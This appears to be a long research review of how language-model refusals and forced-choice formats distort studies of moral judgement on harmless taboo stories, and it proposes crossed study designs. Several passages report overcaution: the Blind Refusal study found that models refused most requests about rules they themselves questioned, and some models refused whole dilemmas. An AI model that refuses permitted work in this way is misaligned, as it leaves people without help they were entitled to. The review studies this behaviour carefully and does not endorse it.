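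Longer deliberation also doesn't explain why turning on the fixed budget changed whether the model answered. Across the whole study, a typical request with the fixed budget used only seven tokens of reasoning. A typical request at the maximum-effort setting used 656, yet that setting produced no usable ratings of the vet dilemmas.

The answer format also affected how often the model gave a usable answer. Under the fixed budget, Sonnet 4.6 answered every rating prompt but gave no usable answer to 29% of the yes-or-no prompts and 44% of the A-or-B prompts. Formatting errors are an unlikely cause, because the same setting produced usable answers to all of these prompts on the other 18 dilemmas. With reasoning off, yes-or-no was the only format in the table that produced any answers. A researcher who chose a format that worked well in one configuration could lose nearly all the data in another.

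Sonnet 4.6 began refusing the two dilemmas between one round of data collection and another, although Anthropic documents the model's identifier as a fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration don't change. A filter or some other part of the service around the model could have changed instead. Huang records the missing replies as "provider content-refusals", which could mean either that the model refused or that something outside it blocked the reply.

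One test helps show whether these refusals favor one side of a moral question. Huang rewrote the closing questions so that "yes" endorsed one course of action in one version and the opposite course in the other. Sonnet 4.5 refused the vet dilemmas every time in both. If it had been avoiding only one course, it could have answered "no" when "yes" endorsed that course and "yes" when it endorsed the other. The story itself probably triggered the refusals, much as sexual topics did in Galarnyk's study, where a Llama model refused rules with opposite moral messages.

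Sonnet 4.6's fixed-budget ratings of the two vet dilemmas are a reasonable guess at its missing ratings with reasoning off. On the other 18 dilemmas, its average scores under the two settings never differed by more than 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. The fixed-budget ratings are also better evidence than ratings from a different wording would be, because the prompt is the same. But nobody can check whether the two settings would also agree on the vet dilemmas, and those are the ones where the settings behaved differently. No similar estimate is possible for Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5, because their tested settings produced no usable answers in these formats.

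Huang left both vet dilemmas out of the main comparison for every model, including the GPT models that had answered every prompt in the table. This makes the published comparison fair, but it covers 18 dilemmas instead of 20. The overall refusal rate would not have revealed the problem. Only 4.3% of all replies in the study were flagged as refusals, but some models had no ratings for a tenth of the dilemmas.

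### When a model interprets a missing answer

Models can misread a person's silence, much as researchers can misread a model's refusal to answer. *Can AI Understand What We Cannot Say?* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with an earlier survey of 627 American women who had had abortions. The survey measured stigma with 20 questions about shame, fear of judgment, isolation and the views of the woman's community.

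Sharma and colleagues created 627 personas with the same overall mix of ages, races, education, religion and reproductive histories as the women in the survey. They asked five models, from the small Gemma-3-4B to GPT-5 mini, to answer the questions as each persona. They ran the full set three times on each model and averaged the results.

Some women in the original survey had not reported how long ago their abortion was, and the prompts for the matching personas stated that this information was "not disclosed". A missing date had no clear relationship with stigma in the human data, but it had a strong one in the models' answers. In all five models, personas with an undisclosed date scored higher on isolation than personas whose abortion was less than a year ago, by 0.52 to 1.96 points on questions scored from 0 to 3 or 4. The equivalent difference among the women was 0.10 and could easily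 have been chance.

This affected the study's broader results, because 195 of the 627 personas had no date. Llama-3.1-8B's average isolation score was about half a point higher with a persona than without one. The missing dates alone are roughly enough to account for that difference, which a reader might otherwise attribute to the model's assumptions about age, race or religion.

The prompt may be partly to blame. A blank on a survey form can mean that somebody skipped a question or couldn't remember, whereas "not disclosed" suggests a decision to keep something private. But the models also overpredicted secrecy when there was no blank to interpret. When asked whether they had ever withheld information about the abortion from someone close to them, 36% of the women answered "never", but no model chose that answer for any of the 627 personas.

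The mistake resembles coding a refusal as "wrong", because in both cases someone fills a gap with the most socially loaded explanation. It is also a problem for studies that use a model as a judge, since a model that takes silence about abortion as a sign of shame might also take silence about incest as a sign of disapproval.

The study's prompt told models to choose exactly one option per question and write nothing else, which left little room to refuse. An instruction like this can produce a full table of numbers from a model that would otherwise have refused, and those numbers look the same as numbers from a model that would have answered anyway. If a model still refused, and did so more often for teenagers or very religious women, the refusals would distort comparisons between groups in the same way that they distort comparisons between two versions of a vignette.

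### Discussing the reasons and declining anyway

A model can refuse a request and still discuss the moral question seriously. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) looked for this in responses to 1,290 short messages asking for help breaking a rule. In most of them there is a good reason to break it: the authority behind the rule has no right to impose it, the rule itself is unjust or absurd, somebody is applying it unfairly, or the person has a justified exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates by family status. A control group of messages involved fair rules that deserve to be followed.

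A Gemini model wrote the messages. Automated checks removed any in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, or in which the method of breaking it gave a tested model a separate reason to refuse. The researchers then sent the remaining messages to 18 model configurations from seven model families. GPT-5.4 judged each reply without information about which model wrote it, recording whether the reply gave usable help and whether it examined the specific reasons against the rule.

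Models declined to help with 75.4% of requests about rules that there was good reason to break, yet 57.5% of all replies to these requests engaged with the reasons against the rule. This engagement seems to have had little influence on whether the model helped. It appeared in 56.5% of the replies that declined and, the published figures imply, in about 61% of those that helped.

Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognize that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway. This goes somewhat further than their measurements. A reply counted as engaging if it treated the rule's legitimacy as an open question, even if it ended up defending the rule. Two human reviewers also checked 200 of the judge's classifications and found that it counted replies as engaging too often. The share of replies that accept the case against a rule and still refuse must therefore be lower than the headline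 figures, and the study doesn't report it.

"Declined" is a broad category here as well, including replies that offered sympathy, general information or a legal alternative, as long as the person still couldn't do what they had asked about. The human reviewers agreed closely with the judge on this classification, so the count is reliable. But suggesting a tenants' association is different from saying "I can't help with that", and a study of moral verdicts should count them separately.

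Some of the refusals had a plausible safety reason. An automated check found that 57.4% of the requests about questionable rules called for knowledge that could itself be dangerous, such as knowledge of cybersecurity. Models still refused 59.6% of the remaining requests, so this danger explains only part of the refusals. The rule's merits did have some effect on the responses, since models helped with only 4.2% of the control requests.

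A model can refuse less often without having better moral judgment. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about questionable rules, the highest share of any model, but it also helped with 33.5% of the requests to break fair ones. Much of its helpfulness came from a general willingness to assist with rule-breaking. At the other extreme, the GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the requests about questionable rules. Counting each refusal as support for the rule would have made these models appear to support nearly every unjust rule in the set, including rules whose legitimacy they had openly questioned.

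These requests differ from a moral vignette because the person making them wants practical help. A model can judge a rule unjust and still refuse to help someone break it, because that person could lose a job or a home. A researcher who presents the story of Julie and Mark isn't asking for that kind of help, so the 75.4% figure doesn't show how often a model would refuse to judge them.

The study is more useful for coding replies. In Pattison and colleagues' data, a model's doubts about a rule, such as a housing rule, were a poor guide to what it did next, even though they sounded like the start of an offer to help. Similarly, a reply about the siblings might point out that both were adults, both agreed and neither was hurt, which sounds like the start of a defense, and then decline to say whether they did anything wrong. The safest label for that reply is a refusal with no verdict.

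## What studies of taboo stories have found, and how far refusals affect them

Only a few studies have given language models harmless taboo stories, or sets of vignettes that include sexual ones. Most of them report one average for all sanctity violations, so the results for the sexual items can't be separated out. They also report little about replies that gave no verdict. To judge how far refusals affect a result, a reader has to work out whether the prompt allowed for a refusal and how the researchers would have scored one.

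### GPT-5 condemned acts and then helped with them

The study closest to Haidt's original research is *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a 2025 preprint. Its title refers to one of Haidt's non-sexual stories, in which a family eats its pet dog after a car kills it. The researchers gave scenarios about taboo acts that harm nobody to OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5.

In the first of two studies, the models judged the acts much as people did but were slightly more lenient, condemning them less and being less inclined toward preventive action. The models' ratings of how wrong an act was depended on how bothersome it seemed, not on how harmful, which is the pattern Haidt's theory predicts in humans. The researchers treat bothersomeness as a stand-in for an emotional reaction, and conclude that a model can pick up the structure of intuitive moral judgment from text alone.

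The result about harm may simply reflect ratings that hardly varied, since such ratings can't predict anything. A model that accepts that nobody gets hurt will rate harm near zero for every story. Human readers are less likely to accept this. Royzman's students expected Julie and Mark to suffer for what they did, and *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* also questions whether people see sibling incest as harmless. A model and a person could therefore condemn the siblings equally often for different reasons. The preprint's abstract gives no harm ratings, so it doesn't show whether they varied.

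A few refusals could also overturn a finding of "slightly more lenient." Suppose people condemn an act 75% of the time, and a model condemns it in 70% of the runs it answers. If the model would have condemned the act in every unanswered run, the gap closes once about 17% of all runs are unanswered. The abstract doesn't report the size of the real gap or the number of refusals, blocked replies or excluded runs. It also doesn't list the stories, so it's unclear whether any were sexual.

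The second study tested GPT-5 in an agentic mode, in which a model carries out tasks as well as answering questions. GPT-5 consistently condemned the questionable acts but often complied when asked directly for help with them. It refused absolutely in a control scenario where the user had an openly malicious purpose, so a general inability to refuse doesn't explain its help with the taboo acts.

Pattison and colleagues found the opposite combination: models questioned a rule but still declined to help someone break it. Together, the two results make it hard to infer what a model judges from its willingness to help. Anyone who codes a refusal as condemnation should, by the same logic, code help as approval, but GPT-5 helped with acts it had just called wrong.

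The preprint treats this gap between judgment and action as a safety problem. That description seems too strong for acts that hurt nobody. A pharmacist who disapproves of casual sex can still sell condoms, and most people would think better of the pharmacist for it. The gap would be more worrying if GPT-5 had also helped in the malicious case.

### Are models milder than people about sanctity?

The other direct evidence comes mostly from the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 of them to 21 models from six companies, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3. The paper's example of a sanctity vignette is the one about the frozen chicken. Kirgis sent each vignette in a separate request so that one answer couldn't influence the next.

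On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the human raters had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The difference was largest for loyalty. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings than the smaller ones. Kirgis describes this mainly as the larger models valuing loyalty and authority less, so it isn't good evidence that models are becoming more relaxed about sex. The paper gives no separate results for the sexual vignettes.

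Kirgis does not mention refusals or explain what happened to replies without a rating. The scoring method makes this omission more important. For 14 of the models, the score is the average of ten replies. For the two Grok models and the five OpenAI models that don't reason before answering, Kirgis took the three most likely tokens, multiplied each rating by its probability and added up the results. The formula in the paper doesn't rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

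Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to "4", 20% to "3" and 15% to "I", the first word of a refusal. If "I" adds nothing to the sum, the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.0, whereas the average of the numerical answers alone would be 3.75. A likely refusal would have the same effect as a rating of "not at all wrong", so the vignettes most likely to be refused would appear the mildest. This error would lower sanctity ratings, which is the direction of Kirgis's finding. It may well be tiny, because a model that has to answer with a number rarely gives much probability to anything else. Kirgis has published the code, so somebody could check.

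Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, tested six chatbots through their public websites: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V-3. The researchers typed in 90 vignettes by hand, five times per chatbot, in a different order each time. The paper's text gives average sanctity ratings for four of the chatbots. The last two columns show how consistently each chatbot rated the same vignettes over the five rounds, where 1 would be perfect consistency:

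| Chatbot | Average sanctity rating (0 to 4) | Consistency, sanctity | Consistency, loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V-3 | 2.92 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Mistral | 2.74 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Grok 3 | 2.58 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.36 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The human average for sanctity was 2.8. Three of these four chatbots were milder, in line with Kirgis, and DeepSeek was slightly harsher. The comparison is rough because the human figure covers a larger set of vignettes.

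All six chatbots were more consistent about sanctity than about loyalty. The consistency statistic compares the differences between vignettes with the differences between rounds, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean firmer conviction. Human ratings of the sexual sanctity items alone run from 1.5 to 3.3. With this much variation between vignettes, a chatbot would score high on consistency even if its ratings shifted a little from round to round.

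Oliver and colleagues appear to have received a rating every time. Six chatbots, 90 vignettes and five rounds would give 2,700 ratings, and the paper accounts for that many one-sentence justifications. The 2,580 degrees of freedom in its main statistical test also fit a complete set. This is a little surprising because the study used chatbot websites, where a filter may check both the prompt and the reply. The researchers don't say whether they ever re-entered a prompt after a refusal, and they mention refusal filters only as something to test in future. They have posted the raw replies, which would show a refusal written next to a rating, but not necessarily a discarded attempt.

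### What an order to pick one number does

The prompts may explain why non-answers were so rare. Oliver and colleagues told each chatbot that it was taking part in a study of ethical decision-making and that its responses should reflect consistent moral reasoning. They then told it to select exactly one rating per vignette and justify it in a sentence, with no hedging. Kirgis asked for the number of one option on its own line and allowed a comment on the next.

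A model writes its reply one token at a time, and such an instruction makes a number by far the most likely way to start. A disclaimer after the number doesn't remove it from the data. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when most of their models refused more often under looser instructions. However, the instruction can't stop a filter outside the model from blocking the vignette.

The ban on hedging also removes replies that are not refusals. Without the ban, if a model wrote "I can see both sides", a coder could label the reply undecided. The vignette scale has no undecided option, because its midpoint is "somewhat wrong". If an undecided model picks the midpoint, its answer is recorded as mild condemnation. McHugh and colleagues avoided this problem by using a neutral midpoint.

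When a prompt allows only a numerical reply, a model's rating of 3 will often be close to what it would have said otherwise. In Huang's study of moral dilemmas, numerical ratings agreed well with the decisions that models reached in free text. But if a model would have refused to discuss a vignette about incest under a looser prompt, there is no free-text verdict to compare with the 3, and the rating could come from a weak leaning or from the wording of the options.

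The strict format is useful for comparing models with people, because the human raters used the same five-step scale and could not decline to answer either. Dropping a model's refusals would mean comparing its answers on the less troubling vignettes with human answers on all of them. But a reader could mistake the average from the strict format for a description of what the chatbot would tell a user who simply asked about Julie and Mark.

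The prompt's request for consistent responses is harder to defend, because Oliver and colleagues wanted to measure whether chatbots judge the same vignettes the same way each time. Some of the stability they found may be due to the chatbots following that instruction.

### Which of two acts is worse?

In the most recent direct test, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues gave models two vignettes at a time and asked which was morally worse, instead of using rating scales. Their sanctity items include a bestiality video, necrophilia and the frozen chicken. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 between January and April 2026, all with reasoning switched off. They left out Claude because Anthropic doesn't provide the token probabilities the method needs.

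The researchers tested whether a model's choices fit any ranking. If a model rates the chicken worse than a disloyal act, and the disloyal act worse than an unfair one, it should also rate the chicken worse than the unfair act. They divided moral concerns into seven kinds, with physical and emotional care as separate kinds, and chose one violation of each kind at six levels of severity. They gave each model all 21 pairs at each level in both orders, which produced 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

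In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fit a single ranking, meaning that the model gave the higher-ranked violation at least half the probability in every pair. Only 8 sets fit a single ranking when the researchers raised that threshold to 90%. Sanctity varied most in position of the seven, ranking at the top in some sets and at the bottom in others.

Much of this instability came from the order in which the vignettes were presented. Swapping which vignette came first changed the ranking, or the places where no ranking fit, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of them, Grok ranked the sanctity violation second worst of the seven in the original order and least bad in the reverse.

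The instability disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's choices over all levels and orders. Four of the five models then had a neat ranking, with physical harm first, sanctity second or third and disloyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking didn't match the model's ranking in any individual set. A model's average for sanctity can therefore look stable even when its individual judgments reverse if somebody swaps two lines of the prompt. People show order effects too, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether the effects are larger in models.

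This study contains the best published evidence on non-answers to sexual taboo vignettes, although it doesn't report a refusal rate. The researchers asked for only a number, 1 or 2, and recorded the probability of each as the first token. Together the two numbers received 99.99% of the probability on average for GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, so refusals can hardly have affected those models' results. The average was 98.9% for Gemini and 98.4% for Llama 4. Gemini sometimes gave some probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%.

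Llama 4's average missing probability of 1.6% does not rule out refusals. Each model received 252 prompts, so the same average could come from a little missing probability on every prompt or from about four prompts that Llama 4 would almost certainly have refused. The scores would not show such refusals, because the researchers rescaled the probabilities of "1" and "2" to add up to 1.

A forced comparison also can't show how often a model condemns either act. The prompt presents both acts as things people might consider wrong, and the only question is which is worse. A model has to choose one even if it would call neither wrong.

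### The complaint that models condemn too little

Language models can be too permissive about sexual taboos, although the usual concern is that they are too prudish. In *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions based on Chinese rules about assisted reproduction. In one scenario, an infertile couple wants to use sperm from the wife's brother. One of the best-performing models missed the ethical problem and encouraged the plan.

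Xu and colleagues consider conception between such close relatives unacceptable in nearly all human moral frameworks, and suggest that models make such mistakes because they lack lived experience and moral feeling. A simpler possibility is that the model misread the family tree, perhaps taking the donor for the husband's brother, and so missed that his sperm would be fertilizing his own sister's egg. In that case, its reply wouldn't show that it judged incest acceptable. The case also involves no sexual act, and Xu and colleagues don't name the model or report how often it gave such an answer. The case does show that a model can answer a question about close relatives and reproduction without refusing or adding a moral warning.

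Low scores on sanctity are also hard to interpret. *MM-MoralBench* (2024) tests models that can process images, and its sanctity scenarios include deviant sexual acts. Human raters found sanctity violations the most wrong, but most of the models performed worst on this foundation. The models also tended to attribute violations to care or fairness instead of the intended concern, so part of the low score may reflect a disagreement about why an act is wrong. Refusals could also lower an accuracy score if researchers count them as wrong answers.

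In that benchmark's human data, which foundation is "most condemned" also depends on the measure. Sanctity had the highest average rating, yet 88.8% of respondents judged the sanctity scenarios wrong, a smaller share than for any other foundation except loyalty. The people who condemned these acts did so severely, while a noticeable minority saw nothing wrong. Even with no missing answers, two studies could reach different conclusions about whether a model is too lenient if one compares its average ratings with those of humans and the other compares condemnation rates.

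Refusals can also affect a study before testing begins. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) reports that a manual check of its scenarios found some that ChatGPT had refused to answer or hadn't understood. Most of the refusals involved extreme or morally intense words, such as "suicide". The researchers had a Chinese model, Ernie Bot, write these scenarios again, then deleted some that made no sense, leaving 472. Refusals during the test would therefore understate the problem, because the wording most likely to cause them had already been removed.

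### Which findings survive the worst case?

A worst-case check counts every non-answer as a result against the finding. It most easily overturns findings based on small differences between averages. It cannot overturn a claim that something can happen, because missing replies don't change the ones already observed.

| Finding | What was published about non-answers | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
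| GPT-5 can condemn a taboo act and still help with it (*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*) | Refusal in a malicious control scenario | Yes, but not "frequently" without counts |
| Three OpenAI models condemn slightly less than people (same preprint) | No count in the abstract | Can't be checked from the abstract |
| Models rate sanctity violations less severely than people (Kirgis) | Nothing | Can't be checked from the paper |
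| DeepSeek V-3 rates sanctity violations more severely than Gemini 2.0 Flash (Oliver and colleagues) | Totals that fit a complete set | Yes, if nobody repeated refused prompts |
| The rank of sanctity can change with the order of the vignettes (Wasson and colleagues) | Probability outside the two permitted answers | Yes, most clearly for GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek |
| A model approved of sperm donation from the wife's brother (Xu and colleagues) | One reply, no rate | Yes, as a single case |

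The condition attached to Oliver's result matters because repeating a prompt until the chatbot gives a rating produces an average that looks complete but leaves out refusals. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how many ratings would have to come from such repeats to erase a difference between two chatbots. DeepSeek's average sanctity rating was 2.92 and Gemini's was 2.36. The two would be equal if about 12% of each chatbot's ratings had replaced refusals, and the missing verdicts had been 0 for DeepSeek and 4 for Gemini. That combination is far-fetched, so refusals probably don't explain the difference.

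Refusals could undermine the comparison with people more easily for some chatbots than for others. Gemini's average would reach the human figure of 2.8 only if about 27% of its ratings had replaced refusals that should have counted as "extremely wrong". The share is about 15% for Grok and only 5% for Mistral. Other studies have found refusal rates on sexual topics ranging from zero to well above these levels, so the claim that Mistral is milder than people about sanctity depends heavily on its ratings being complete.

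The same calculation isn't possible for Kirgis without the number of missing replies, counted separately for the sexual vignettes. If models refused mainly the few items about sex with animals or corpses, nearly every verdict on those acts could be missing even with an overall non-answer rate of 2%.

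## Study designs that separate the topic from the verdict

Most studies of taboo stories ask a model only for a judgment. If the model refuses, the reply doesn't show whether it was avoiding the topic or the judgment. A researcher can find out by also giving the model tasks about the same story that require no judgment, and by repeating the same tasks with other stories.

### Crossing the story with the task

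The design has four stories and four tasks. The researcher runs all 16 combinations, each in a new conversation. The stories should be about equally long and similar in tone, so that they differ mainly in these features:

| Story | Sexual | Taboo | Clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julie and Mark, the adult siblings, have sex once | Yes | Yes | No |
| A family eats its pet dog after a car kills it | No | Yes | No |
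| Two unrelated single adults have sex on a trip | Yes | No | No |
| A man steals an elderly neighbor's savings | No | No | Yes |

For each story, the model has to either summarize it, answer a factual question about it, state a named country's law on the act, or give a verdict. A summary requires the model to write about the act. The factual question may not, since "France" is a complete answer to where Julie and Mark were traveling. The legal task is close to a judgment, but the researcher can check the answer.

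If the model refuses even to summarize the sibling story, the topic is probably the trigger. If it completes the other three tasks and declines only the verdict, the trigger is probably the request for a judgment. If it also won't say that stealing from an elderly neighbor is wrong, it may refuse to judge anybody.

Here is an invented example with two of the stories and two of the tasks:

| | Refuses to summarize | Refuses a verdict | Added by asking for a verdict |
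|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling story | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| Eaten-pet story | 2% | 8% | 6 points |
| Added by the sibling story's topic | 53 points | 52 points | |

The model refuses the sibling story about as often when asked only to summarize it as when asked to judge it. Asking for a verdict raises the refusal rate by only 5 or 6 percentage points for either story, which suggests that the topic causes most of the sibling-story refusals. A researcher who had asked only for verdicts would have seen refusal rates of 60% and 8%, and might have concluded that the model was especially unwilling to judge incest.

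The story about two unrelated adults helps to show whether the 53 points reflect sex in general or incest in particular. If the model also refuses to summarize that story about half the time, sex alone is enough to trigger the refusals. This is plausible, since one Llama model in Galarnyk's study refused a rule about married couples having sex.

With 200 runs per combination, the effect of the topic is far too large to be due to chance. But the 5-point difference between the two tasks for the sibling story has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 750 runs per combination.

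The similar increases of 5 and 6 points can also obscure a difference between the stories. Suppose the model would refuse a verdict in every run where it would refuse a summary. For the sibling story, it would then be willing to give a summary in 45 of every 100 runs, but would refuse a verdict in 5 of those 45, or 11%. For the pet story, it would refuse a verdict in 6 of 98, or 6%. So when the model is willing to summarize the story, it is almost twice as likely to refuse a verdict on the sibling story as on the pet story.

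### What the crossed design cannot identify

The design measures what triggers refusals, but it doesn't recover the missing verdicts. For the sibling story, 60% of the verdict runs are still non-answers, so the lowest and highest possible condemnation rates remain 60 points apart.

The design also doesn't fully rule out disapproval as the reason for avoiding the topic. A person who finds the story revolting might refuse to retell it, and a developer who disapproves of incest might train a model to avoid the subject. Refusals of the story about unrelated adults would make disapproval a less likely explanation but wouldn't rule it out.

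A filter on the model's replies might block more summaries of the sibling story than verdicts on it, because a summary has to mention sex and a verdict such as "They did nothing wrong" does not. The summary task would then overstate the model's own reluctance, so the researcher should count blocked replies separately for each task.

Asking the model to help somebody commit the act would be a poor fifth task because the results of Pattison and colleagues suggest that a refusal to help does not show how the model judges the act.

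### Making the model choose

The simplest way to get more verdicts is forced choice, in which the prompt lists the permitted answers and tells the model to pick one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined how this affects a model's answers. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements on subjects such as the economy, religion and sex. Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to force a choice.

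When Röttger and colleagues listed the options without telling the models to choose one, four of their ten models gave no valid answers. The best model gave a valid answer to 76% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them, the model said it couldn't express an opinion. The model argued for both sides in 63 and for one side in 22, and the researchers classed only 6 as refusals. Forcing a choice would therefore have turned many ambivalent replies into agreement or disagreement.

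More forceful prompts didn't reliably produce more answers. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt threatened bad consequences. Both versions of GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers whatever the prompt.

Röttger and colleagues also asked two of the models to respond to each statement in their own words, for example in a blog post, while taking a clear stance. GPT-3.5 usually agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple-choice answers but usually disagreed with them in written ones, and a Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. In a taboo study, a similar tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements would raise the condemnation rate if the statement were "What Julie and Mark did was wrong" and lower it if the statement were "They did nothing wrong".

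These models are old, but the method is still common. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same test and acknowledges that fixed options capture less detail than open answers. It defends them as a consistent way to compare models on a large scale, and cites earlier evidence that models lean in the same political direction on different tests. This defense is reasonable for claims about which way a model leans. For taboo stories, similar evidence could support the claim that a model usually condemns the siblings, but not that it condemns them exactly 70% of the time.

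### Giving the model a way to decline

A researcher can add "prefer not to answer" to the options, which makes refusals easy to count. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested this with questions about social bias. Models used the extra option, but adding it rarely changed their preferences by more than 5 percentage points. The distribution of their definite answers was close to the one under forced choice.

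This is some evidence that forced choice doesn't always distort a model's views. But the questions weren't about sexual taboos, and a model that declined most of the time could behave differently. The study also found little relationship between how often models chose the neutral option and how unequally they treated social groups. A model that often declines to judge taboo stories could likewise be either severe or tolerant when it does answer.

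A taboo study should offer "I can't decide" and "I prefer not to answer" as separate options. *Think Again!* (2025), a study of models' opinions and preferences, has models select a designated refusal option if they refuse to answer. However, the example of a refusal in its prompt is "No opinion", which could also be a sincere answer.

Adding or removing an answer option can also change the relative probabilities a model gives the others. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a survey question about the importance of family. With all the options present, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. Without "not at all important", which had received almost no probability, these might become 75% and 15%, so the first answer would go from 12 times as likely as the second to 5 times as likely. Researchers therefore need to ask the question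 both with and without the option to decline.

People also decline to answer when given the option. In the European survey data that Wightman and colleagues used, the median respondent answered all 47 questions about values, but 13.2% gave no answer on how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment, and 14.9% didn't place themselves on a left-right scale. Both were among the questions that at least one model never answered. A vignette study that gives people and models the same option not to answer can compare their non-answers as well as their verdicts.

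### Asking the same question in several ways

Rewording a question can reduce non-answers. Himmelreich got far more clear answers about the trolley problem by asking whether an act was permissible instead of what the user should do. For the siblings, "Was it morally permissible?" is likewise less of a request for advice than "What should Julie and Mark have done?" But these are different questions and, as with the trolley problem, their answers can differ without contradiction.

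Rewording a prompt can reverse a model's verdict even when the meaning seems unchanged. Röttger and colleagues tried ten versions of the sentence that introduced each statement. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its thoughts, but disagreed when the prompt asked for its view. Its answers reversed in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and the Mistral model's did on 14.

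The answer format can have a similar effect. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), replacing a neutral choice between A and B with a yes-or-no question in English raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The German and Polish versions showed no clear pattern, so researchers need to test a format in each language they use.

Final preferences alone don't show whether option labels affected a model's choices or how many replies contained no definite choice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment in which models decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's preferences. About a fifth of the replication's 50,000 replies contained no definite choice, and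 the analysis excluded them.

Rating scales avoid the words "yes" and "no" and allow for degrees of wrongness. Huang asked models to rate each moral dilemma in 24 ways, varying the scale's length, which end was positive, the moral word used, and which of the two actions the model rated. For the typical model configuration, about 90% of the variation in ratings between forms came from the forms themselves and 10% from chance differences between repeated runs. Running ten wordings 20 times each should therefore reveal more than running one wording 200 times.

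In Huang's data, the choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" accounted for about 45% of the variation between forms, while the length of the scale hardly mattered. A study of taboo stories should therefore vary the moral word before it varies the number of points on the scale. Scales also have a drawback, because a model may discuss a story but refuse to rate it.

Averaging a model's answers over a single pair of opposite questions doesn't guarantee a neutral result, because the two wordings may not be true opposites. In Huang's study, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newer models, leaned strongly toward the affirmative verdict whether the question used "approve" or "oppose". The lean measured 0.42, where 1 is the maximum, and fell to 0.13 when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping that one word.

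### Base models and chat models

Comparing a chat model with its base model, which hasn't gone through the training that produces most refusals, might seem to reveal the verdict behind a refusal. *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of this comparison. It collected 699 statements in five languages on immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy.

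Pistilli and colleagues tested base models by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, using six versions of the question. They asked chat models whether a statement was true and had another model rate the written reply. They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. Both versions' answers showed the most disagreement with statements about immigration and social welfare, but the chat version's answers received fewer neutral ratings.

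This comparison can't show what the chat training did, because the measurement method changed along with the model. A cleaner study would compare the two versions' next-word probabilities and, separately, their written replies. Even then, a base model's answer is a prediction of how a text would continue. If it predicts "wrong" after the sibling story, that may show how people usually write about incest, and the chat model may have learned a different verdict in training. The method also works only if the developer has released the base model.

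The five chat models in the study produced 351 refusals, 257 of them from Alibaba's Qwen. The most common reason given in Qwen's English refusals was a lack of access to real-time information, while Llama's was that a response could perpetuate something harmful. An average over the five models would mostly reflect Qwen's refusals and hide this difference in stated reasons.

### Repeating the study on another date

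Because results can change within days, as Himmelreich's did, a study of taboo stories should run the whole set of stories and tasks at least twice, some weeks apart. Each session should run them in random order, so that a filter change partway through affects all the stories, not just those run last.

Huang repeated identical dilemma prompts after intervals of three days to four weeks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8%, compared with 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's average position across the dilemmas barely moved because its individual changes mostly canceled out. An average over many taboo stories could be equally stable while the verdict on Julie and Mark changed, so researchers should check each story as well as the average.

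### When clinical wording changes the story

Rewriting a sexual story in clinical language can make the model refuse less often, but it can also change what the model is judging. A clinical version would probably leave out the siblings' enjoyment and their greater closeness afterwards, which are part of the evidence that nobody was hurt. It might also read like a medical case and draw attention to pregnancy or genetic risk, and human participants judged the cousin version of the story more harshly after reading about risks.

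Emotional distance may change moral judgments even when the facts stay the same. Pistilli and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which people made more utilitarian choices when they read moral dilemmas in a foreign language, probably because the foreign language had less emotional impact. A clinically worded version of the sibling story might affect human readers similarly.

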